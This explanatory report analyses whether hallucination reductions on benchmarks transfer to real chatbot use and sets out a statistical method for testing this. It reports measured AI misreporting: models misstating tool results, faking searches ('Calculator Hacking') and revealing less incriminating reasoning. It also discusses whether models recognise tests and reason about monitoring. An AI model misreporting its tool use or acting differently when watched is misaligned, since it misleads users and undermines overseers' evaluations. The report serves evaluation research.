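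In May 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's new default model, produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on "high-stakes" prompts in areas like medicine, law and finance (The Verge, 2026). It also said that the new model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on especially challenging conversations that users had flagged. If the high-stakes prompts were the benchmark and the flagged conversations were the unseen prompts, the transfer ratio would be about 0.7.

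This ratio is encouraging but only rough evidence of transfer. OpenAI ran both tests internally, so the model's developers may have seen either set before. "Fewer claims" may also partly reflect shorter answers rather than more reliable ones. Still, the reduction was smaller on the flagged conversations, where the choice of prompts should have favoured the newer model. Some of these conversations may be hard for any model.

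In October 2026, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again used flagged conversations, this time to test GPT-6.1 Terra, a fast, low-cost model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, describes "a significant step up on factuality and coding" and compares the model mainly with GPT-5.6 Terra. It also recommends the model to outside developers for high-volume work such as reading invoices and entering the details into accounting software. Errors in that kind of work would rarely appear in flagged ChatGPT conversations, so improvement on those conversations is little evidence that the model makes fewer of them.

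OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also gives scores on an "internal hallucination benchmark" of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This benchmark probably measures what the models say about themselves, not how often they get birthdays or references wrong. The announcement lists the scores under alignment, and the text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" of misleading claims that a model makes about its own capabilities. In one such evaluation, Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make inaccurate claims, and the two benchmark scores differ by about the same factor.

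These scores also changed after OpenAI first published them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was 66% lower than Sol's with the original figures and 79% lower with the temporary ones. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. Noise of that size is large relative to a rate of 4%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the system card didn't give the number of test items.

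### Replaying ordinary conversations with a new model

A random sample of conversations avoids the bias towards errors that users noticed. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to use such a sample, called Deployment Simulation. The developer picks user messages at random from recent chats with the current model. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then grades the new replies for unwanted behaviour. After the release, the developer grades a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way.

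This method is especially relevant to transfer because it includes a check after release, which compares the test result with what users experienced. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, for example, the forecast might be 15 or 6.7.

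The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the most convincing because the researchers made them before anyone on the team had looked at the production results used to check them. They registered a first set publicly in March 2026, before the release. In April, after the release, they registered a revised set based on a more realistic simulation.

Several of the tracked behaviours involve false statements. The table gives their rates per 100,000 replies, with the forecasts based on conversations with GPT-5.2.

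| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated Facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Conceals Uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying About Tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claims Real-World Experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Calculator Hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that the rate of Fabricated Facts would fall by 52% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but it rose by 20%, to about one reply in 310. The prediction was wrong by a factor of 2.5, while assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only 1.2.

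The forecast for Lying About Tools was much better. This category covers replies that misstate what a tool returned or attribute an invented result to one. The simulation correctly predicted that the rate would roughly triple. So the method can detect an increase in one kind of false statement and miss an increase in another, even when both forecasts come from the same conversations.

Over all 20 behaviours, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found no evidence that the simulation predicted rates better than assuming no change. The simulation's forecast was closer for 11 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better on the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer for 8. Fabricated Facts was not among these because its rate changed by less.

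The researchers also disclosed an error that had made this forecast look better than it was. They had registered GPT-5.2's rate for Fabricated Facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The forecast of 127.2 would have correctly predicted an increase from 74. They found the mistake after seeing the results, and correcting it weakened the case for their method.

### What "Fabricated Facts" counts

The definition is much narrower than the name, which suggests a general measure of hallucination. A reply counts only if the model presents information as true after indicating in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) that the information is not true. A wrong birthday doesn't count if the model's reasoning treats the date as correct. The category therefore leaves out most of the errors that theory predicts for arbitrary facts.

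The rise from 267.7 to 322.3 therefore does not show that GPT-5.4 made more factual errors than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 could have made far fewer errors overall but slightly more false statements that contradicted its own reasoning. Similarly, a fall in this rate would be weak evidence that a model had become more accurate.

The rate also depends on how much the model reveals in its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. If graders applied the same definition to Astra, the rate could fall only because the reasoning contained fewer admissions. Checking answers against reliable sources would avoid this problem.

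GPT-5.2's measured hallucination rate depends heavily on the definition used. Aigazine, an AI news site, summarised OpenAI's results for the model on thousands of prompts designed to mirror real ChatGPT conversations. The table compares those results with the model's Fabricated Facts rate and its result on HalluHard, the benchmark of long answers with citations.

| Test of GPT-5.2 with reasoning | What counts as an error | Rate |
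|---|---|---|
| Production conversations | A reply presents as true what the model's reasoning indicates is false | 0.27% |
| Prompts resembling ChatGPT use | A claim is false | 0.8% |
| Prompts resembling ChatGPT use | A response has at least one major error | 5.8% |
| HalluHard, with web search | Mostly claims whose source is missing or does not support them | 38.2% |

The rate of major errors is more than 20 times the Fabricated Facts rate, although both tests are meant to represent ordinary ChatGPT use. Most of this gap probably comes from the definitions, because a grader that checks facts also counts honest mistakes. The HalluHard rate is higher still because its questions are harder and every claim needs a supporting source.

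The size of the reported improvement also depends on the baseline. According to Aigazine, GPT-5.1 had a major error in 8.8% of responses, compared with 7.3% for GPT-5. GPT-5.2's rate of 5.8% was therefore 34% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 21% lower than GPT-5's, because part of the drop reversed the earlier increase.

Results for a single model can also change between reports. In OpenAI's 2025 chart for conversation-like prompts, GPT-5 with reasoning had a claim-level rate of 4.5% and a response-level rate of 4.8%. In Aigazine's later figures, those rates were 1.1% and 7.3%. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the model's settings. GPT-5.2's response-level rate of 5.8% would therefore look worse than GPT-5's if compared with the older 4.8%, but it is better than the 7.3% in the later report.

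### Why the simulation can miss

A forecast of this kind can fail because users ask the new model different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the model's real working conditions. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had already had with it. The prompts were the same, so any difference from its real replies had to come from the simulation. They also compared GPT-5.4's replayed replies to its own users with its replies to GPT-5.2's users, which isolated the effect of the prompts.

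The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from that behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed the mismatch. Calculator Hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was 21 times more common in production than in the forecast. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

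This suggests that what users asked changed only modestly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, at least in ways that affected these behaviours. But a factor of 2.5 is large compared with many improvements developers report, since halving a rate is a factor of 2. The models were also similar and only a few months apart. A new tool or a much more capable model could change what people ask far more.

Rates also typically varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also updating the models' standing instructions during that time. A 20% rise in Fabricated Facts could therefore partly reflect which weeks the researchers sampled. They suggest using the most recent conversations, which should be more like those in the coming weeks.

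The method is also limited for factual errors in long conversations, because each replay keeps the older model's earlier replies and replaces only the next one. If the older model made up a paper in its first reply, the new model may build on that error, although it might never have made it itself. The new model's own early mistakes also can't affect its later replies. The researchers simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, but HalluHard found that hallucination in answers with citations rose over three rounds. Longer simulations might therefore be worth the effort for requests that call for citations.

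### Conversations missing from the sample

Even a random sample represents only the conversations eligible for it. The ChatGPT study included only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, chats by OpenAI's own employees, and all use of ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, and the API, which outside developers use to build the models into their own products. The study covered only versions of the models with reasoning, so it also excluded ChatGPT's faster replies.

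These exclusions probably matter more for citations than for everyday advice. The sample would leave out a law firm drafting briefs in an enterprise account, a student uploading papers and asking for a literature review, and a company's software calling a model through the API without web search, where the model has to answer from memory. Nobody has published fabrication rates for these uses alongside the ChatGPT figures, so it is unclear how much including them would change the overall rate.

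The error rate also depends on how the sample weights people. OpenAI sampled user messages uniformly, so someone who sends 200 messages counts 200 times as much as someone who sends one. Suppose one person sends 90 messages about cooking and gets errors in 1% of the replies, while ten people each send a single request for references and face a 20% chance of an error. The rate per message is 2.9%, but the average person's rate is about 18%. The rate per message is better for estimating the total number of errors, and the rate per person for estimating what a typical user can expect.

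### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private traffic, so the OpenAI team tested whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations, could replace it. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and come from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. The team took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply.

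Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI conversations. An error of that size could hide a 59% drop in a model's rate. Some of the error might cancel out when researchers compare two models on the same conversations. But forecasts from WildChat were right about which of two models would do better in only 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is a useful starting point for outsiders, but a poor basis for deciding whether a modest reduction is real.

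Outsiders also can't read the full reasoning of OpenAI's models. When the graders worked without it, the average error for behaviours such as deception rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this could be due to chance. The definition of Fabricated Facts depends on the reasoning, so outsiders could not apply it as written. They could still check the replies for false claims and invented references, which requires only the text that users see.

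WildChat has another weakness as a test of transfer. Any developer can train on it, so some models may have already seen its prompts. Chen and colleagues, for example, used WildChat prompts in their experiments on rewarding accurate answers. Private conversations from last month are much less likely to have been used in training.

### Models can tell a test from a real chat

A benchmark could also give a misleading rate if models behave differently when they recognise a test. The OpenAI researchers gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts and asked it to classify each one as real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, but 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from ordinary tests. The tests were usually identifiable by their format, such as prompts that looked like exam questions. Most of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying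 out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

Two of the tests used short-answer questions, one on competition mathematics and one that OpenAI keeps private. GPT-5.2 recognised almost all of these transcripts as tests. Factual benchmarks such as SimpleQA use a similar format, so models can probably recognise them too, although the study did not include any such benchmark.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that knowledge. The researchers also searched the models' reasoning for any mention of how someone might grade or monitor the answer. They found it in 62% to 76% of transcripts from tests designed to reveal deception or cheating, but in only 0.8% to 1.5% of those from the two question-and-answer tests and 0.12% of real conversations. There is therefore little sign that GPT-5.2 answered factual questions differently because it had realised it was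 being tested.

The format of a question could still affect a model's answers even if the model doesn't reason about being tested. Right-or-wrong grading in training could teach a model to guess when a question looks like an exam and to be more careful in conversation. Fan and colleagues found the opposite, with models abstaining far more on short questions than in long answers with references. A benchmark of short questions could therefore overstate or understate the hallucination rate in ordinary use, depending on how the developer trained the model. Tests built from real conversations avoid much of this uncertainty because they keep the format people use.

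### How the mix of prompts determines the overall rate

Suppose developers could measure the error rate for every kind of request perfectly. The overall rate would still depend on how often people make each kind. As with individual prompts, each type contributes its share of prompts (w) times its error rate (e):

overall error rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

In the table's invented example, a new model makes half as many errors on factual questions and a quarter fewer on citations, but does no better on general help, such as editing an email.

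| Type of prompt | Share of prompts | Error rate, before → after | Errors per 10,000 prompts of all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| General help | 90% | 1% → 1% | 90 → 90 |
| Factual questions | 9% | 10% → 5% | 90 → 45 |
| Citations | 1% | 40% → 30% | 40 → 30 |
| **All use** | 100% | 2.2% → 1.65% | 220 → 165 |
| **Factual questions and citations only** | 10% | 13% → 7.5% | 130 → 75 |

If ordinary use means every prompt, the new model's error rate is 1.65%, which is 25% lower than the old model's. If it means only prompts that seek facts or references, the rate is 7.5%, which is 42% lower. The broader definition makes the model look more reliable but its improvement look smaller, because it adds many general-help prompts, on which errors are rare and the new model is no better than the old one.

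The transfer ratio also depends on which prompts the developer counts. If its benchmark contains only short factual questions and shows the full 50% cut, the ratio is 1 for users' factual questions, 0.85 for factual questions and citations together, 0.5 for citations alone, and 0.5 for all use. The developer could therefore report nearly complete transfer or only half.

When the mix of prompts stays the same, the formula leads to a simple rule. The overall relative reduction is the average of the reductions for each type, weighted by each type's share of the old errors:

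overall reduction = sum over types of (share of old errors) × (reduction for that type)

In the example, factual questions caused 90 of the 220 old errors, or 41%, and citations caused 40, or 18%. The overall reduction is therefore 0.41 × 50% + 0.18 × 25%, which is 25%. Citations are only 1% of prompts but account for 18% of the old errors, so a sample with too few of them will give inaccurate estimates of both the error rate and the improvement.

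The mix of prompts can change, though. Users who hear that a model has become better at references may ask for more of them. If citations rose from 1% to 2.9% of prompts in the example and general help fell by the same amount, the new model's overall error rate would be 2.2%, the same as the old model's, even though its rate on each type of prompt had stayed level or fallen. To separate the effect of the new model from that of the new mix, a developer can calculate the new model's rate with both the old shares and the new ones.

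Ordinary use can be defined by the mix of models as well as the mix of prompts. In OpenAI's 2025 chart on production-like prompts, the response-level rate fell from 22.0% for o3 to 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking, a 78% reduction. For the models that answered without extended reasoning, it fell from 20.6% for GPT-4o to 11.6% for gpt-5-main, a 44% reduction. If the faster models handled half of all replies both before and after the change, the overall reduction would be 62%. If they handled nine-tenths, it would be 47%, and the result for the reasoning models alone would overstate the benefit to most users.

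Developers can best determine these shares for their own products because they hold the conversations. Outsiders can still apply the formula by publishing a separate error rate for each type of request. A law librarian could then weight citations heavily, while a company that uses a model for customer emails could ignore them.

### Ordinary use as a fact-checker defines it

Independent testers choose the questions they consider important. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple factual queries to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's staff scored the answers by hand for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

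These questions are not a random sample of what people ask. Questions about voter ID may be a tiny share of a chatbot's traffic, but a wrong answer could stop someone from voting. Full Fact in effect gives such questions much more weight than their frequency would. That is reasonable for a charity concerned with public information, as long as nobody treats the result as an average over all use. OpenAI did something similar when it reported GPT-5.5 Instant's results separately for medicine, law and finance.

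Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and that none repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive civic topics. However, they sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In one case, a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer.

OpenAI's Fabricated Facts category would miss most errors of this kind, because a model giving an outdated rule would usually not mark it as false in its reasoning. The HalluLens definition would also exclude an outdated rule that matched the model's training data. A developer could therefore report a large reduction in hallucinations under either definition while people still got wrong answers about their entitlements.

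Asking the same question every day shows whether a chatbot's answers are stable, which most benchmarks miss. If a chatbot gives the right answer on six days out of seven, a tester who asks once will probably record it as correct, while one user in seven gets the wrong answer. But if Full Fact asks each question once a day, 70 days of testing produce 1,540 answers from each chatbot to only 22 questions. The results are much better evidence of whether answers are stable than of how a chatbot would do on a different set of civic questions.

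Full Fact plans further assessments over the next year. It has published its questions and reference answers, so developers could correct their models' answers to those questions before the next round. New questions on the same topics would show whether an improvement extended beyond the published ones.

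## How to design a test of transfer

A small team can test transfer by running two versions of a model on a series of prompt sets, each a step further from the developer's benchmark. If the improvement disappears at a step, the team learns what the improvement depended on. The team needs API access to both versions, some public records and a few weeks to check answers by hand.

### Setting the claim and the grading rules

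A testable claim that a new version hallucinates less must specify the rate, the population of queries and the size of the effect. For example, the team might test whether the relative drop in the error rate on questions about the birthdays of people with a Wikipedia article is at least half the relative drop on the benchmark. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments for outside testers, recommends settling such definitions in advance because they limit what anyone can later claim from the results.

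NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Transfer concerns the wider set, where the margin of error is larger because it has to account for chance in which questions the tester sampled.

The team also has to decide how to grade vague wrong answers. Sample grading instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) treat them as incorrect but not as hallucinations. Under that rule, a new version of the model could lower its hallucination rate just by replying "in the 1950s" instead of naming a wrong date. It is safer to count such replies as wrong, or at least report them separately.

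The team should then publicly register the claim, the rules and the planned analysis before seeing any results. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation did this and also froze its graders, but it registered a wrong baseline figure. Registering the script that calculates each figure, after a trial run on made-up data, makes this kind of error less likely.

### Six steps away from the benchmark

Suppose the benchmark asks for the birthdays of fairly well-known people. The table gives six further sets of prompts and, for each one, the most likely explanation if the improvement shrinks there.

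| Step | Example | If the improvement shrinks here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same facts, reworded | "On what date did this physicist's parents first hold her?" | The new version learned the benchmark's wording |
| 2. New people of similar fame | A physicist the benchmark leaves out | It learned the benchmark's answers |
| 3. Obscure people | A footballer in a minor league | The gain depends on how common the fact is |
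| 4. New kinds of fact | The year a bridge opened | The developer tuned it for one kind of question |
| 5. Citation requests | "List five papers on this disease" | Its caution applies only to short answers |
| 6. Long conversations | The same citation requests, after nine other exchanges | The gain wears off as the conversation grows |

For the last step, the team should write the user's messages in advance and have each version reply to all of them. Each version's earlier mistakes then stay in the conversation as it writes its later replies.

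Each set also needs some questions with no answer and some works that do not exist, but the team should score these separately. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports that between two releases of the larger model, the share of made-up things it declined to describe rose from 61.5% to 87.9%, while its error rate on short questions about real things rose from 54.0% to 59.6%. Averaging the two tests would have hidden the rise in errors.

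### Drawing fresh questions and keeping them sealed

Public records such as Wikidata, library catalogues and company registers hold millions of facts that nobody has turned into test questions. The team can pick entries at random, match people to those in the benchmark by a measure of fame such as page views, and check each answer against a second record. For non-existent works, the team can pair real authors with invented titles and search for each pairing to confirm that no such work exists.

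No person or work should appear in more than one set, apart from the reworded questions, because a fact learned from one set could help with another. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) uses 700 development questions and 700 test questions that have no people or things in common.

HalluLens, by Bang and colleagues, acknowledges that a test is harder to reproduce when its questions change every time. A team can draw two sets of new questions for one of the steps and check that they give similar hallucination rates. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompts before the test so that others can later verify that nobody changed them.

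Both versions already exist, so the test prompts can't leak into their training. The prompts could leak into the training of later versions, because the developer may keep what the team sends through its API. NIST avoids this in a new testing programme, initially for image analysis, by running models on hidden data in a closed environment. A small team testing a commercial model usually can't do that, so it should draw new questions for the next comparison.

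### Running both versions

Both versions should get identical prompts, in random order and over the same few days. Because developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, the team should request dated model versions where the developer offers them. It should run each prompt several times, perhaps five, with search off and then with search on. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses this design and includes a term for each prompt in its analysis, so that repeated answers to one question do not count as independent evidence.

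Test results may also depend on whether the model's reasoning is on or off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on increasing amounts of harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse. Kaplan studied misbehaviour rather than factual errors, but a team that tests only the default setting could miss a similar difference.

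Kaplan also compares a model with itself. The team can do the same by treating two runs of the old version as if they came from different versions. The difference between them should be close to zero, and if it isn't, something is wrong with the procedure. Once the team has the repeated runs, this check needs no further ones.

### Comparing at equal coverage

Coverage is the share of questions that a version answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem of comparing models with different coverage. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly and the second 8%, but this doesn't mean that the first is better at judging when to abstain. The second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered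 only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

The remedy is to compare both versions at the same coverage. Suppose the old version answers 440 of 500 questions and the new one answers 290. The team ranks the old version's answers by how consistently it repeated them over the five runs, then withholds the 150 least consistent. If the old version now makes as few errors as the new one, users could have got the same reduction in errors by discarding the old version's unstable answers.

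Zhang and colleagues made a demanding comparison between a model trained to abstain and the same model before that training, with its answers filtered by how much their meaning varied between runs. The original model would have been wrong on about 84% of the questions the trained model declined, and on 85% of those the filter rejected. The trained model still made fewer errors at equal coverage because it also answered more questions correctly.

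Paired results can separate these two sources of improvement. Suppose an old version answers all of 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. The new version corrects 5 of those 40, declines 25 and still gets 10 wrong. It also gets 2 questions wrong that the old version got right, and declines 5 more of them:

errors after = errors before − (corrected − newly wrong) − wrong answers withheld = 40 − (5 − 2) − 25 = 12

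Of the 28 errors avoided, 25 come from abstaining and only 3 from better answers. The model also withheld 5 correct answers, which the team should report alongside the 28 avoided errors.

The loss of correct answers can be much larger. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a model with a 25% error rate, well-calibrated confidence, and a typical published ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. Even when that ability was at the top of the usual published range, the loss was about 28%. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a HalluLens task on which Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted, but declined 57% of the answerable questions.

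Lower coverage doesn't always mean fewer correct answers, though. *MuninAI* (2026) describes software that helps research groups use language models. With it, the model gpt-oss-20b answered 63% of one set of questions instead of 84%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 52% to 10%. Correct answers therefore rose from about 41 to 56 per 100 questions.

### How many prompts the team needs

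To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a team that gives each version different prompts needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts per version, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. For a fall from 10% to 5%, this gives 432, and a common variant gives 435. A fall from 10% to 8% would take about 3,200.

Giving both versions the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, because the versions tend to get the same questions wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" gain in precision. Suppose both versions are wrong on 3% of prompts, only the old one is wrong on another 7%, and only the new one is wrong on another 2%. The error rates are still 10% and 5%, but about 275 prompts are now enough.

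Asking related questions raises the required number of prompts again. If the team asks five questions about each topic and the results within a topic have a correlation of 0.2, it needs 1.8 times as many prompts (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 495. The increase can be larger. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct margin of error was three times the simple one. Rewordings of a single question are an extreme case, and Kaplan counts all six versions of each question as one unit.

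Repeated runs also help. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, taking ten answers to each instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that, with paired prompts, variation between a model's repeated answers usually mattered more than the choice of questions. But repetition can't make up for a narrow set of topics. The free Python library *evalci* (2026) handles paired and clustered comparisons.

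With search on, a version may make no errors in some sets, which makes relative reductions awkward to calculate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* handles zeros by adding 0.5 to the error count and 1 to the number of replies, so no errors in 500 replies becomes a rate of about 0.1%.

### Correcting for a grader that makes mistakes

Most teams use another language model to grade the answers. That model might catch 90% of wrong replies but also mark 5% of the other replies as wrong.

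| True error rate | Measured error rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 5% | 9.25% |
| 2% | 6.7% |
| 0% | 5% |

When hallucinations are rare, most of the errors the grader reports are false alarms. A real fall from 10% to 5% would be measured as a fall from 13.5% to 9.25%, so a 50% reduction would appear as only 31%. This bias is worse where errors are rarer, so it can also distort the transfer ratio.

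Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that medical researchers use for imperfect screening tests:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the second row of the table, this gives (9.25% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 5%. The team can estimate the catch rate and false-alarm rate by grading a sample of replies by hand.

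The hand-checked sample has to be fairly large. If the team checks 100 error-free replies and finds that the grader wrongly flagged 5 of them, the false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 11%, and the corrected error rate could be from zero to 8%. With 1,000 error-free replies and 50 false alarms, the range for the corrected error rate narrows to between 3.3% and 6.3%. When errors are rare, most of the hand-checking should therefore go to error-free replies. Lee and colleagues suggest checking about ten replies of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining checks.

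The grader may also treat the two versions differently, for instance because one writes longer answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, but two graders scored it about 12 points lower. Applying the same correction to both models increased the error, making Gemma 3 appear 22 to 33 points behind. A team should therefore hand-check a separate sample from each version.

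The choice of grader also adds uncertainty. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between graders creates an error that adding questions cannot remove. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, in two applications, standard errors were 53% to 70% too small when they ignored choices such as the grading model and its instructions. Running two or three different graders over the same answers would at least show how much the result depends on the grader.

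### A worked example

Suppose a team runs two versions of a model, without search, on a benchmark of 2,000 birthdays and on 500 new prompts for each of the six steps. All the numbers are invented. A reply to a citation request counts as an error if it includes at least one work that doesn't exist. To keep the arithmetic short, the example scores one run per prompt and uses the other runs only to rank answers by consistency.

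On the benchmark, the grader marks 772 of the old version's 1,760 answers as wrong and 239 of the new version's 1,180. Hand-checking suggests that the grader catches 95% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of right ones, for both versions. The corrected number of wrong answers is (239 − 0.05 × 1,180) ÷ 0.90, or 200, for the new version and 760 for the old one.

A paired comparison requires knowing which answers were misgraded, but the formula corrects only the totals. The team therefore checks every flagged answer by hand, along with a random sample of the rest. The seven sets contain about 3,400 flagged answers, which take a little over 110 hours to check at two minutes each. The table gives the counts after these checks.

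| Prompts | Old version: right / wrong / abstained | New version: right / wrong / abstained | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (2,000) | 1,000 / 760 / 240 | 980 / 200 / 820 | 74% |
| Reworded | 245 / 195 / 60 | 243 / 52 / 205 | 73% |
| Similar fame | 240 / 200 / 60 | 227 / 63 / 210 | 69% |
| Obscure people | 95 / 325 / 80 | 86 / 114 / 300 | 65% |
| New kinds of fact | 200 / 230 / 70 | 185 / 77 / 238 | 67% |
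| Citations | 190 / 290 / 20 | 210 / 240 / 50 | 17% |
| Long conversations | 170 / 310 / 20 | 175 / 295 / 30 | 5% |

So far, the improvement seems to carry over almost completely to every kind of short question, with a loss of at most 15 correct answers per 500. But the new version declines to answer far more often, so the team now withholds the old version's least consistent answers until both versions answer the same number of questions in each set.

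| Prompts | Wrong at equal coverage, old → new | Only old wrong / only new wrong | Reduction | Transfer ratio before matching | Transfer ratio at equal coverage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 400 → 200 | 260 / 60 | 50% | | |
| Reworded | 100 → 52 | 62 / 14 | 48% | 1.00 | 0.96 (0.62 to 1.30) |
| Similar fame | 105 → 63 | 64 / 22 | 40% | 0.93 | 0.80 (0.45 to 1.15) |
| Obscure people | 150 → 114 | 66 / 30 | 24% | 0.88 | 0.48 (0.20 to 0.76) |
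| New kinds of fact | 110 → 77 | 60 / 27 | 30% | 0.90 | 0.60 (0.25 to 0.95) |
| Citations | 270 → 240 | 70 / 40 | 11% | 0.23 | 0.22 (0.04 to 0.40) |
| Long conversations | 303 → 295 | 56 / 48 | 3% | 0.07 | 0.05 (−0.11 to 0.21) |

The row for obscure people shows how to calculate an interval. Errors fall from 150 to 114, so the new version makes 0.76 times as many, a reduction of 24%. Dividing by the benchmark's 50% gives a transfer ratio of 0.48. The variance of a reduction is approximately

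(new errors ÷ old errors)² × (only old wrong + only new wrong) ÷ (old errors × new errors) × clustering factor

If related questions inflate the variance by a factor of 1.5, the variance is 0.76² × 96 ÷ (150 × 114) × 1.5, or 0.0049. The same formula gives 0.0015 for the benchmark. The standard error of the ratio is √(0.0049 + 0.48² × 0.0015) ÷ 0.50, or 0.14. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.48.

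This shortcut leaves out the uncertainty from matching coverage. A bootstrap, which redraws whole topics at random thousands of times and repeats the entire calculation each time, would include it. It would also handle the reworded questions better, because they share their facts with the benchmark.

For obscure people, the ratio drops from 0.88 to 0.48 once coverage is equal. Much of the improvement for this group came from extra caution, which carried over and spares users many false answers. The part that simple filtering could not reproduce carried over only about half as well.

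### What would count against transfer

The team should register a threshold along with the claim. With a threshold of 0.5, an interval entirely below 0.5 counts against transfer at that step, and one entirely above it counts in favour. In the example, the improvement transfers to reworded questions but not to citations or long conversations. The other three intervals include 0.5, so 500 prompts were too few to decide those steps. An interval that includes zero doesn't by itself count against transfer, because a very small test would almost always produce one.

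With six steps, at least one could pass or miss the threshold by chance, so the team should decide in advance which step matters most. For a developer that advertises fewer invented references, that would be the citation step. If the interval for citations had an upper limit of 0.40, a transfer ratio of 0.96 on reworded birthday questions would not support the developer's claim.
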